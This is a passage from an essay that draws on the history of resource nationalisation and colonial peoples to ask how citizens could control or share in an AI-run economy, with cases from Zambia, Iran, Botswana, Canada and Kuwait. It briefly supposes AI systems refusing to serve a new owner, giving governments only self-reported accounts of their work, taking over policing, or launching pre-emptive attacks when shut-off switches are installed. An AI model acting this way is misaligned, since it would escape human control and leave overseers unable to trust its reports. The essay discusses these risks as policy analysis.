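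They nevertheless doubt that competition will settle everything. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in character, and all of them have found users. At the crucial time there may be only a few leading companies, or one, that can afford to give up a little profit. Markets also put hardly any pressure on how an AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are rare. Early choices can last, too, if the public gets used to AI that refuses to do wrong and is shocked by AI that doesn't. Finally, governments and companies could agree in advance on what their systems will and won't do, ideally in a way that each can check. These arguments are convincing for coups and other emergencies, because a policy of refusing to take part costs an AI company little in ordinary times. The arguments are weaker for farmland, where kindness to people would cost an AI-run economy money every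 year.

British sugar planters lost ground to less humane competitors when they could no longer buy slaves and their rivals still could. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent in 1850. Its campaign against the slave trade survived this loss partly because sugar from its West Indian colonies had been worth only about 4 per cent of national income, and factories and other trade kept the country rich. Britain also had the strongest navy in the world and could force weaker competitors such as Brazil to follow its rules. Caring AI systems might likewise need enough other sources of strength to withstand the losses their scruples cause, and enough power to impose those scruples on rivals. Systems with that much power could also impose their rules on people, who would have no comparable power to resist.

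## Taking over the modern sector through nationalist politics

Most colonised peoples formed parties, took over the state and used it to tax, regulate or buy out the mines, oilfields and plantations. This could work even where the owners had little need for most of the population, because the people outside the modern sector were a majority in the country where its assets were located.

### From an election to a copper mine

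Zambia's nationalists went from winning an election to seeking majority ownership of the copper mines in under six years. In colonial times the British South Africa Company, a private firm, collected a royalty on every ton of copper under treaties its agents had signed with African chiefs around 1890. Kenneth Kaunda's party organised in the mining towns and the villages, and in January 1964 it won the first election in which almost every adult could vote. Kaunda's government then told the company that it would take the royalties after independence with or without an agreement. The company gave them up that October, on the eve of independence, for £4 million, half of which Britain paid. In June 1969 voters approved a change that let parliament amend the constitution's protection of private property without a referendum. In August Kaunda asked the mining companies to sell the state 51 per cent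 of their shares.

Zambia's border mattered as much as its people's votes. Colonial officials had drawn it with little regard for the people living there, but other governments recognised it, and after 1964 everything inside it came under Zambian law. The mines' shareholders lived mostly in South Africa, Britain and the United States and had no vote in Zambia. Aboriginal Australians could not take over the modern sector this way because settlers outnumbered them. People whose country contained none of the AI-run economy's machines could not do so either.

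### Why investors lost their bargaining power

The American economist Raymond Vernon explained in 1971 why governments could so often rewrite the contracts their predecessors had signed. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his theory, known as the obsolescing bargain. Before it invests, a foreign company has skills the country lacks and can go elsewhere, so the government has to attract it with generous terms. Once the company has dug a mine and built a smelter, it can't take them away, and the government can use them as leverage. If the mine then makes far more money than anyone expected, and most of it goes abroad, the old terms look worse every year. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, so the country depends less on the company.

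The equal split from the bargaining example shows how much the terms can change. Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and earns 30 a year before tax. The company could earn 15 a year by investing its 100 elsewhere. Once it has built the mine, it could sell the equipment for only 10, and investing that elsewhere would earn 1.5 a year.

| | State alone | Company alone | State gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
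| Before the company builds | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Mine built, state cannot run it | 0 | 1.5 | 14.25 | 15.75 |
| Mine built, state can run it and sell the ore | 20 | 1.5 | 24.25 | 5.75 |
| Mine built, but buyers boycott the state and the company expands elsewhere | 0 | 12 | 9 | 21 |

The state's income nearly doubles when the company commits itself, and rises again when the state can manage without the company. The last row is roughly what happened to Iran.

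Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, counted how often governments in developing countries took over foreign firms. He counted one "act" whenever a government forced any number of foreign firms in a single industry to give up their property in a given year (Kennedy 1992, *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*). If he had counted each firm separately, one huge oil company in Peru would have counted as a single case and Sri Lanka's tea estates as 233. The number of acts rose from fewer than ten a year at the start of the 1960s to 83 in 1975, then fell to 17 in 1979.

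Of the more than 300 governments that Kennedy studied in 79 countries, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985. Nineteen of the 28 had come to power through coups, revolutions or wars of independence. Only seven, including Kaunda's, had won power through elections or peaceful mass movements. The leaders of the other two, Morocco and Trinidad and Tobago, were trying to quieten radical opponents, and the old owners there may have kept effective control.

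Revolts at the time do not seem to have caused the takeovers. Minor's *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity* reran a statistical study that had linked the two and found that internal war accounted for at most 6.5 per cent of the differences between countries. In 35 of the 50 countries, there was less such violence in the years of the takeovers than in the decade before. Unstable export earnings were a better predictor. This suggests that governments took over mines and oilfields more because they were short of money than because they feared revolt.

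Kobrin thought takeovers became rarer mainly because governments had learned to tax and regulate foreign companies, and so could get what they wanted without owning them. Governments had also nationalised nearly all the big mines and oilfields by 1976, so there was less left to take. Memories of colonial rule were fading, and indebted countries needed foreign money. Kennedy was less convinced that governments had decided so dispassionately. Iran's revolutionaries took over foreign firms in 1979 and 1980 to get rid of the shah's allies, even though the Iranian state was already very good at controlling those firms. But Kobrin's explanation is encouraging for people who mainly want an income from the modern sector and a say over it, because competent taxation and regulation may be enough.

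### Iran takes its oil and cannot sell it

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, ran Iran's oilfields and the world's largest refinery. Between 1933 and 1948 it made £115 million in net profit and paid £118 million in tax to Britain, but only £69 million to Iran, according to figures cited in *The Oil Issue in Iran* (Painter and Brew, 2023). Iran, which owned the oil in the ground, got 23 per cent of the three sums combined.

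In 1949 the company offered to raise its payment from four shillings a ton to six, but it would not change the rest of the contract, which ran until 1993. Its chairman dismissed the Iranian finance minister as a trader who could be bought. The shah made the minister sign the agreement, but a handful of nationalist deputies kept it from coming to a vote. In February 1951 the company offered to share profits equally, according to Country Studies' *Mossadeq and Oil Nationalization*, but by then much of the public wanted to nationalise the whole industry. Parliament voted to do so in March, and in April the shah appointed the nationalists' leader, Mohammad Mossadegh, as prime minister.

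Iran kept the oilfields, but the British technicians left. Britain froze Iran's money in London and organised an embargo on its oil. *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) explains that the embargo worked so well because the big oil companies controlled the world's tankers and could pump more oil in other countries. By September 1951 Iran was exporting no oil, and within months the world market had recovered. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) puts the country's oil output at 242 million barrels in 1950 and 10.6 million in 1952.

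Mossadegh tried to make Iran manage without oil revenue. The government printed money to cover its deficit, imports fell, and other exports grew. Farming made up most of the economy, and the harvests were good. *The Collapse Narrative* says this might have worked if Mossadegh had kept the country politically stable. American officials were sure it would fail and feared that a bankrupt Iran would become communist. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped Iranian officers and politicians overthrow him. The shah's new government let a consortium of foreign companies, 40 per cent of it American, run the oil industry for the next twenty years.

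By 1953 no major oil company needed Iranian oil, so Iran's nationalisation is the one closest to the case where an AI-run sector doesn't need humans. Iran's farmers could feed the country, as a human-run sector might. Owning the wells gave Iranians no influence over an oil industry that could do without them. Ownership didn't bring them peace either, because foreign governments still cared about what Iran might become and whether other oil countries would copy it.

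### Zambia owns its mines but does not run them

Zambia's takeover was much friendlier. Officials of the copper companies had discussed a hypothetical takeover at the Zambian Economics Club in December 1968, and Minor notes that they raised technical questions but did not object to the idea. But *Navigating Nationalisation* finds that executives of American Metal Climax, the US company that was the largest shareholder in one of the two copper companies, had not expected the takeover. They first asked the US State Department to put pressure on Zambia, then focused on limiting their own losses at the expense of other shareholders.

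Time's *Mining* reported that, under Kaunda's terms, the state would pay for its 51 per cent stake out of future copper profits. Leases of 25 years would replace perpetual ones, and a 51 per cent mineral tax would replace the old royalty and export tax. The tax would take 51 of every 100 units of profit. The state's shares would entitle it to 25 of the remaining 49, before income tax, but for years much of that money would go to the former owners to pay for the shares. The tax gave Zambia more than the shares did, and collecting it did not require Zambian mining engineers.

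The state became the majority owner on 1 January 1970, as NZPA-Reuter's *Kaunda Controls Copper Groups* reported. Sedgwick (1969) pointed out in a British socialist newspaper that shares in Anglo American, the South African parent of the other copper company, kept rising after a takeover that some on the left had greeted as a blow against capitalism. Investors stayed calm partly because the companies kept contracts to manage the mines and sell the copper. Zambia had only about a hundred university graduates at independence and could not have replaced the managers quickly. The government ended the contracts in 1973, but first had to pay off what it still owed for the shares.

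Copper prices collapsed soon afterwards. Annual output fell from 630,000 tonnes in 1975 to 250,000 in 1998, according to Mining Weekly's *Zambia to cede control of mining investment holding company*, and the state company ran up debts of $800 million. The government then sold the mines, the biggest of them to Anglo American. State ownership was only partly to blame, because cheap copper would have hurt any owner. But Kaunda had banned opposition parties in 1972, so for most of the period Zambians could not vote out those running down their largest asset. They voted him out in 1991, at the first election in which other parties could stand again.

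### Botswana keeps renegotiating

Botswana got much more from its diamonds without expelling the company that mined them. The South African firm De Beers found the first big deposit in 1967, a year after independence. In 1975 the government raised its stake in the mining company, now called Debswana, to 50 per cent. African Arguments' *Botswana has always driven a hard bargain with De Beers* (2023) stresses that Botswana was then mining fewer diamonds than Congo, so the size of its output cannot explain its success.

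A better explanation is that De Beers kept diamond prices high by buying most of the world's supply and releasing it slowly. A large producer that sold independently could have pushed prices down, so Botswana had bargaining power even while it depended on De Beers to run the mines.

The government also gained leverage whenever its agreements with De Beers expired, because the company then had to negotiate for access again, like a new investor, but with its mines already in place. The state sold 10 per cent of Debswana's diamonds itself from 2011 and 25 per cent from 2020, and in 2023 it threatened to leave the partnership unless it got more, according to African Arguments' *Why is Botswana rethinking its deal with De Beers?*. The threat was partly a bluff. A lawyer quoted in ISS Africa's *Is the Botswana–De Beers model marriage on the rocks?* could see no credible replacement for De Beers.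 Still, the deal signed in February 2025 lets the state sell 30 per cent for five years and 40 per cent for the next five, and the share could reach 50 per cent if the two sides extend the agreement. In return, De Beers got mining licences that run beyond 2029. Reuters' *Botswana signs long-delayed diamonds deal with De Beers* (2025) notes that Botswana had earlier expected to reach 50 per cent within ten years.

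Botswana has held competitive elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. Unemployment and inequality are still high. The country's bargaining position has also weakened because factories now make cheap diamonds that most buyers cannot tell from mined ones, a change that neither voters nor negotiators could do much about.

### Whether a state could capture AI

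The three countries needed assets that could not be moved away, people who could run them and buyers for the product. Their citizens also needed a state that was accountable to them, or they would gain little from the state's success. AI meets some of these conditions better than copper did and others much worse.

The obsolescing bargain held in mining and oil but hardly at all in high-technology manufacturing. Eden and colleagues explain that factories are smaller and easier to move, and that foreign engineers' knowledge is hard to copy. A country stays dependent on a company that keeps bringing in new technology. Mexico's government had the most bargaining power over foreign carmakers before they arrived, because the companies wanted to sell to Mexicans. The companies' power grew once they had built up links with local suppliers and dealers.

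AI companies are somewhat like copper mines, but much more like car factories. A data centre's building and power lines can't be moved. Its chips, which account for most of the cost, can be taken away by lorry, and they lose their value much faster than an oilfield does. If the best chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, then six years after seizing a data centre, a government that could not buy new chips would get an eighth as much work from the same power as a rival with the latest ones.

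Model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, are hardly tied to any location. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte, which a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could send abroad in under 14 minutes. A government taking over a data centre might find that the owners had deleted the model and were running it in another country. It would do better to obtain its own copy before any dispute began.

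The plants that make advanced chips are much closer to mines. They cost tens of billions of dollars, take years to build and are mostly in Taiwan. But their most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable them remotely if China invaded. An owner who can switch off a seized asset from abroad has more leverage than the British technicians, who could only go home.

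Staffing the industry might be easier than it was in Zambia. A state that took over an AI-run mine or factory would get the skills along with the equipment, provided that the AI systems accepted their new owner. If they refused, the state would lose all those skills at once and have no foreign graduates to hire instead. A milder failure is more likely to go unnoticed. Ministers could own 51 per cent of an AI company and appoint its board, yet still rely on the company's own systems for information about what those systems were doing and earning. Zambia's government depended on its managers in the same way, but it could train Zambians to replace them.

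Foreign buyers would matter less to a country with its own data centres than they did to Iran. Iran could use only a fraction of its oil at home, whereas such a country could use its data centres to treat patients, teach children and design machinery even if nobody abroad would trade with it. The equivalent of the oil embargo would be a refusal to sell the country chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

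Only some countries have much of an AI sector to take over. Irwin and colleagues describe a "Compute North" of rich countries that have most of the advanced chips and can make rules for them, and a "Compute South" that has to rent computing power. Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A majority in Kenya or Peru could win every election and still have no legal power over the AI systems its economy relied on, except to decide whether to let them in and on what terms. Mexico's government was also strongest in controlling entry, so this power is worth something, but much less than ownership.

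### Citizens who already have the vote

Colonised people had to win control of the state before they could use it to take over the modern sector, and that took nationalists decades. Most citizens of today's democracies can already vote, and their governments can tax, regulate or buy AI companies now, while those companies still need power connections, building permits and engineers. These citizens could still lose control of their governments, or leave it unused until it no longer helps.

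People have lost the vote on a large scale before. The number of registered black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, after the state introduced literacy and property tests. Planters needed these men's labour as much as ever, but that did not protect their vote. An AI-run economy would raise a further danger if AI systems ever got the vote, because systems that can copy themselves could outnumber people within days. People would then be a minority of voters, as Aboriginal Australians are in Australia.

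Elected governments also lose to companies that can leave. When Canada tried to take more control of its oil industry in the early 1980s, foreign oil companies moved their drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and got the American government to take their side. Eden and colleagues say this defeated the programme. Allies can matter as much as mobility. The American copper company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile before the government nationalised its mines in 1971, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda, another American company whose mines were nationalised, had no domestic allies and received no compensation at the time. AI companies have customers in every industry and contracts with several armies, so they will have plenty of allies.

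Botswana's method looks the most useful for voters who want to keep their options open. A government could license data centres, or supply them with power, only for a fixed period and renegotiate the terms at each renewal. Companies would resist, and some would build elsewhere. But the threat to end a licence is credible only while the government can enforce it. In the no-need case, AI systems might also do the policing, so enforcement may depend on whose orders they follow.

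### Five degrees of control over capital

Most current proposals for sharing AI's wealth don't specify who would control the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such proposals by how much control they give citizens.

Philanthropy gives citizens no leverage over the owners of the robots, who hand over money each year, perhaps because each expects the others to. With a universal basic income, the government taxes the owners and pays everyone cash, so citizens have only their votes. A sovereign wealth fund gives them slightly more leverage, because the state owns shares, collects dividends even if the company moves abroad, and can vote as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves and receive the dividends directly. They would have the most leverage if each owned some of the equipment itself, fitted with a device to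 redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a scale like this simplifies a good deal. A democratic state that used a large fund aggressively might give people more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders who never vote. But a fund is only as reliable as the government that manages it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court allowed it.

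Personal shares are harder for a governor to cut, but their owners can sell them. Russia gave vouchers for shares in state companies to nearly its whole population in 1992, and many people sold them straight away for very little, much as Indian landowners had lost their plots after 1887. A share scheme would therefore probably have to limit sales. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to provide shares rather than pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. First, people used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Second, widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, so each person's shares benefit the neighbours too. Third, a state can manage investments, or fit switches to machines, more cheaply than millions of individuals could.

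They also take seriously the objection that rich countries might keep supporting people whose work earns little, as they now support pensioners. Each wealthy taxpayer pays partly because the others would punish anyone who cheated. But a shock could break this arrangement, or the rich could renegotiate it, and the people living on the transfers would have no say.

### What a switch would be worth

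Trammell and Ho compare the switches to a strike, because people could use them to withhold machines as workers once withheld their labour. They present the idea as a principle taken to its limit, and warn that putting destruction devices on vital infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. But the comparison holds only for certain machines, for the same reason that strikes lose their force.

In the largest economy in the strike table, computing is worth 800,000. If citizens owned a tenth of it and switched off their share, they would lose 80,000, probably most of their income, and nobody else would lose anything. If they controlled a power grid that the other 720,000 depended on, switching it off would stop the whole economy. To be effective, a switch therefore has to control something the rest of the economy cannot do without, such as electricity or chip production, regardless of who owns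 it.

The other owners would then have good reason to build their own power stations, as they would to get around any of Restrepo's bottlenecks. The switches would keep working only if the law required them on all new equipment and inspectors, human or otherwise, could check that they were installed, which would take the same honest government that the switches were meant to replace.

Who may press the switches also matters. If any one citizen could stop a power station, a blackmailer or a hacker could too. Requiring half the population to agree would be much safer, but using the switch would then be as hard to organise as a general strike, and people would have to be ready to go without electricity themselves. The switches could also provoke the kind of pre-emptive attack by AI that Salib and Goldstein fear. Devices that temporarily redirect machines instead of destroying them would be less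 provocative and would harm their users less.

### Public stakes and bans in 2026

Governments have so far taken only small steps along the scale. An American law of July 2025 created a small version of universal basic capital. It gives $1,000 to every citizen born in the country between 2025 and 2028, to be invested in a fund of American companies. The child normally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. If it grew by 7 per cent a year, it would be worth about $3,400 after 18 years.

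In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, one of the few companies that make advanced chips in the country. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions and got no seat on it, whereas Zambia's ministers had chosen most of their companies' directors.

Voters can also use the state to stop the machines from being built. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems that show certain warning signs of it, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Also in November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups asked a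 court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to the trade publication Claims Journal.

A ban would avoid most of what defeated Mossadegh, because nobody would have to run a seized data centre or find buyers for its output. However, while Iran's oil stayed in the ground when the foreign companies left, AI researchers forbidden to build a system in one country can try to build it in another. Congress could make that harder by restricting chip exports, but only while the best chips depended on American technology. After that, it would need the agreement of China and any other country able to make them.

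## Peoples the modern sector did not need

Nationalist parties could take over mines and oilfields because they spoke for most of the people in the country. Some colonised peoples were too few to do the same, and settlers did the work that might otherwise have given these peoples leverage. Their histories are the closest precedents for life beside an AI-run economy, and the outcomes varied widely. Some of these peoples died out, while the Inuit of northern Canada now run a territory of their own, mostly on federal money.

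### The Great Lakes before and after 1815

From about 1650 to 1815, Europeans around North America's Great Lakes depended on the people who lived there. French traders bought beaver skins from native hunters, and French governors needed native warriors against the Iroquois and the British. The native villagers, many of them refugees from Iroquois attacks, wanted guns, kettles and an ally. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes a world in which whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". Each side tried to win the other over by appealing to what it believed the other valued. Both often guessed wrong, but shared customs grew out of the misunderstandings. The French governor, whom the villagers called Onontio, played the part of a father who gave presents and settled quarrels.

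After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, cut back the presents to Native villages, which he regarded as bribes. In 1763 warriors from many villages, some of them led by Pontiac, captured eight British forts. Britain recalled Amherst, brought back the presents and barred settlers from land west of the Appalachians, a measure ministers had begun planning before the revolt. The villages no longer had a French governor to turn to, and they regained their position mainly through the damage they could do.

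After American independence, native peoples could play Britain and the United States off against each other. Britain still held Canada and wanted native allies, and the Shawnee leader Tecumseh fought on its side in the War of 1812. But the peace treaty set no boundaries for native land, and many of Britain's native allies felt betrayed. *Re-drawing the Line*, Kiel's short history for the US National Park Service, describes how American officials feared another British-Indian alliance and built new forts. Their fear was unfounded, because British trade was moving from furs, which native hunters supplied, to grain and raw materials. The Americans saw little need for native allies once the British had gone.

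The settlers did want the land. Their population in Illinois grew from about 12,000 in 1810 to 476,000 in 1840. In 1838 soldiers marched about 850 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas, and more than 40 died on the way. A Potawatomi man who had fought beside the British in 1812, at the age of 20, was 46 at the time of the march.

A simple auction shows why the villages lost so much when peace came. Suppose a village's support is worth 20 to Britain and 15 to the United States. Britain has to offer at least 15, or the village will side with the Americans. If peace lowers those values to 2 and 1, Britain needs to offer only 1, even though the village has as many fighters as before.

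*'Colonialism' and the Fourth World* (Gartrell 1986) cites a historian's view that by 1830 the British Empire no longer needed the Indians of what are now Ontario and Quebec. Britain nevertheless kept giving presents until 1858, which suggests that an obligation can outlast the need behind it by a few decades. The Indians of the western prairies were no longer needed by the 1860s.

White dates the end of the middle ground to when Indians could no longer force whites to deal with them. The number of settlers probably did as much to bring that about as the Indians' loss of usefulness when the fur trade declined. Such arrangements were also rare. Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, doubts that the idea fits many other places, because it requires roughly equal power on both sides.

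### Colonies that lived on native labour and colonies that did not

Gartrell had studied Uganda and wanted to explain why ideas about colonialism drawn from Africa fitted Canada so badly. She sorts colonies by how many settlers came and who did the work. In Uganda few settlers came, and Africans grew the crops. In Kenya a settler minority relied on African labour, and in Jamaica planters imported enslaved people. In Canada, the United States and Australia, settlers became the majority and did most of the work themselves. Wolfe later made a similar distinction between labour and settler colonies, but Gartrell says more about what each kind of government had to do and how its subjects could resist.

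A government that depended on native labour had to keep its workers alive and usually had to leave them enough land to feed their families. The humane treatment that missionaries demanded therefore also served employers' long-term interests, though employers in a hurry ignored both the missionaries and those interests. In a settler colony, humane treatment meant giving up land and money and brought no labour in return. Settlers expected the government to clear the inhabitants off the land, but it professed beliefs that ruled out killing them outright. Gartrell writes of people in this position that "their very lives hang on a moral premise".

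Gartrell thinks we should be surprised that settlers who wanted the land, and had no use for the people on it, did not exterminate them more often. The Argentine army did wage campaigns of extermination in the nineteenth century, and disease and settler violence wiped out the Beothuk of Newfoundland. She explains the survival of other peoples by the beliefs of officials, who by then could not openly approve of mass killing, and by governments' need to look legitimate to their own voters. The peoples who survived were still not free. Canada controlled Indians' movements more strictly than Britain controlled those of Africans in its colonies. From 1885, Indians on the prairies needed a pass from a government agent to leave their reserve.

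The two kinds of colony also produced different politics. African peasants and miners could petition the government and appeal to humanitarian campaigners in Europe, and they could back their appeals with strikes, boycotts, withheld crops, riots and the weight of numbers. A small minority whose work nobody wanted had almost none of this leverage. Gartrell writes that "the threat of political embarrassment" replaced material threats. The minority could point out that the government was breaking its own principles, such as the rule of law and respect for property and contracts. Businesses depend on those principles too, so a government could not casually drop them to help one mining company.

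This worked best in liberal democracies. When indigenous peoples founded a world council in the 1970s, delegates from Latin America reported quite different experiences from those of delegates from liberal democracies.

Gartrell compares two scenes from the television news of the time. In one, Canadian police gently arrested Haida elders who were blocking a logging road on Lyell Island, off British Columbia. In the other, South African police used whips and guns against young black rioters. The Haida had a sympathetic audience, and in 1987 the Canadian and provincial governments agreed to end the logging and create a park, which the Haida later gained a share in running. Black South Africans met far more violence but could do far more damage. Gartrell doubted that South Africa could follow Algeria or Kenya, because it had no distant ruling country to withdraw. In 1994, after strikes, boycotts,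 unrest and foreign sanctions, black South Africans elected a government of their own.

### Payments to people nobody employs

Colonial governments normally took more from the colonised in taxes, crops or labour than they gave back. In the Canadian Arctic after the Second World War, the government did the reverse, paying family allowances, pensions and welfare to Inuit whose work brought it very little. The anthropologist Robert Paine called this welfare colonialism in 1977. Gartrell believes that no earlier colonised people had received more from the state than it took from them in taxes and labour. That comparison leaves out their land, which could be worth much more than the payments.

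There were several reasons for the payments. Killing the inhabitants had become unthinkable, but companies wanted the north's oil, minerals and rivers, and paying people was the easiest way to free up the land. Rich countries were also building welfare states to prevent unrest among their own poor, and native people had a claim to support as citizens as well as a special claim as natives. Finally, whole towns came to depend on the income from providing services to native people. Teachers and shopkeepers in these towns benefited from the Inuit staying there but did not need their work.

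The money did not give the Inuit a say in government decisions about them. In 1953 and 1955 officials moved about 90 Inuit from northern Quebec and Baffin Island to the High Arctic, then broke a promise that they could return after two years. By the time the government apologised in 2010, the Inuit had gained a good deal of power over their own affairs. In 1999 Canada created Nunavut, a territory where about 85 per cent of the population is Inuit. Federal transfers pay for more than four-fifths of its budget.

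Nunavut is probably the most hopeful precedent in colonial history for people in a human-run sector. Its people won self-government even though Canada had little need for their labor. But Canada wanted clear title to the land, and the presence of Inuit residents helped support its claim to Arctic waters. Canada also gave up very little, because Nunavut's roughly 40,000 inhabitants are too few to outvote the rest of a country of 40 million.

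Gartrell notes that welfare colonialism existed only in a few rich countries with very small colonised minorities. The arithmetic is simple:

cost as a share of national income = share of population paid × payment ÷ average income

Paying half the average income to 2 per cent of the population costs 1 per cent of national income, while paying it to 90 per cent costs 45 per cent. An AI-run economy could afford the larger payments more easily if it grew. Paying everybody today's average income would take all of today's national income, but only a tenth of national income if the economy were ten times larger.

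In 1986 Gartrell feared that government deficits and falling demand for unskilled workers would lead to cuts in spending on indigenous people. In Canada this spending rose instead, at least in the long run. Federal spending nearly tripled in the decade after 2015, partly because a human rights tribunal had ruled that the government was underfunding child welfare on reserves.

### Surplus people in India, Indonesia and South Africa

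Poor countries have far larger groups of people whom employers do not want. The anthropologist Tania Li argues that farmers who lose their land to a plantation will not necessarily find work on it or in a city. Factories can now open anywhere in the world, so new jobs may not appear where the farms were lost. Future Earth's *When the land is needed, but the people are not* (2019) reports that the oil palm plantations she has studied employ one worker for every ten hectares. If each farming family had lived on two hectares, one plantation job would replace the livelihoods of five families.

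Li (2009), in *To Make Live or Let Die?*, asks who would act to keep such people alive, and why, when they are not even useful as a reserve of cheap labour. She answers by comparing India with Indonesia. In India, a "right to food" campaign put together a programme that helped people survive. The campaign grew out of the drought of 2001, when people were going hungry while the government stored more than 50 million tonnes of grain. Activists petitioned the Supreme Court, which ordered state governments to serve cooked lunches in primary schools. A 2005 law entitled each rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year, and a 2013 law gave about two-thirds of Indians a right to cheap grain.

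In Indonesia, the people most likely to have led such a campaign were dead. The Indonesian Communist Party had claimed three million members, and its farmers' organisation had pressed for land reform. In 1965 and 1966 the army and allied militias killed at least 500,000 people, most of them communists or people they accused of being communists. Li argues that the killings left those who later lost their land "radically exposed".

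The contrast between India and Indonesia is less sharp than it looks. Indonesia is richer, and about a quarter of its children were stunted around 2020, compared with more than a third in India. Indonesia also began selling cheap rice to poor households in 1998, during an economic crisis and the mass protests that brought down its dictator, Suharto. So Indonesians were not worse off on average. But Li's argument is about what happens to people when they lose their land, and on that it is persuasive. Unlike the Inuit, landless Indians numbered in the hundreds of millions, and politicians wanted their votes.

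In South Africa, people the economy did not need gained a political say through workers it did need, and kept it after the economy stopped needing many of those workers too. Under apartheid, the government forced about 3.5 million people off their land or out of their homes between 1960 and 1983, and sent many of those it considered surplus to crowded "homelands". People there had little economic leverage, but many had relatives in the mines and factories who could strike. The 1994 settlement gave both groups the vote. The gold mines, which employed more than half a million people in the late 1980s, now employ fewer than 100,000. About a third of the country's workforce is unemployed, and more than a third of the population receives a government grant.

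### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In the Gulf states, migrants do most of the work but have almost no say, while citizens do little of it and receive most of the benefits. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, put migrants at roughly 94 per cent of the workforce in Qatar. Migrants make up about four-fifths of the workforce in Kuwait and three-quarters in Saudi Arabia.

Gulf states need migrants but can replace any particular group of them. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait before Iraq invaded in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. The Palestinian leadership sided with Iraq, and within two years of the invasion nearly all the Palestinians in Kuwait had left, during the occupation or under pressure after it. Kuwait hired other foreigners in their place.

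Qatari citizens, by contrast, can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded Mechanize, the company where Assadi works, see this as a glimpse of life after full automation. They compare humans to Qatari citizens and AI systems to the migrants. They calculate that if the US economy were ten times larger, the country could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

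The comparison with Qatar holds only while AI remains as powerless as a migrant worker there. Qatar can deport a foreigner who makes trouble, and Qataris command the police who would do it. If AI systems did the policing as well as the other work, the equivalent would be a Qatar whose migrant workers were also its armed police.

Bahrain, a poorer neighbour, came a little closer to this. Its Sunni ruling family has long recruited police from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries, while hiring few people from the Shia majority. In 2011 large crowds demanded an elected government. The security forces put the protests down with help from Saudi and Emirati forces, and dozens of people died. The rulers stayed in charge throughout, so the foreign police endangered citizens but not the state.

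Kuwait's citizens used to have much more say in government than other Gulf nationals. From 1963 they elected a National Assembly that could block laws and question ministers. On 10 May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, which let him and his government make laws alone (International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024)). Voters had elected the assembly only a month earlier, in the fourth election in four years (DW's *Kuwait* (2024)).

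Since then the government has also reduced the number of people who would vote for any future assembly. It has taken citizenship from more than 50,000 people in recent years, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). The government says it is fighting fraud. About 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens (The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026)), so roughly one citizen in thirty has lost citizenship. In August 2026 a decree took the right to vote and stand for election from naturalised Kuwaitis (Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026)). In September the highest court sentenced former members of the assembly to up to three years in prison for offences including challenging the emir's powers and spreading false news (Gulf Centre for Human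 Rights' *Kuwait* (2026)).

Kuwaitis who remain citizens have so far kept their state jobs, housing support and free health care, despite losing their parliament. But the government decides who remains a citizen and so who gets these benefits. Gulf media reported that a billionaire was among those who lost citizenship in October 2026, so private wealth did not prevent it.

The assembly may return. Kuwait's rulers had suspended it twice before, in 1976 and 1986, and New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait's Parliament* finds grounds for hope in that history. But the second restoration is a less comforting precedent, because it followed a moment when the rulers badly needed their citizens. In October 1990 the ruling family was in exile in Saudi Arabia, with Iraqi troops in its palaces, and it wanted its people's loyalty and the sympathy of American voters. It promised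 leading Kuwaitis that it would bring back the constitution, and it held an election two years later.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

The Gulf may be undemocratic because of its oil, or it may have been undemocratic anyway. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and region. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, hand out favours and pay for police, and that it makes a country rich without the schooling and factory work that usually help people to organise. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" argument depends heavily on Ross's explanation.

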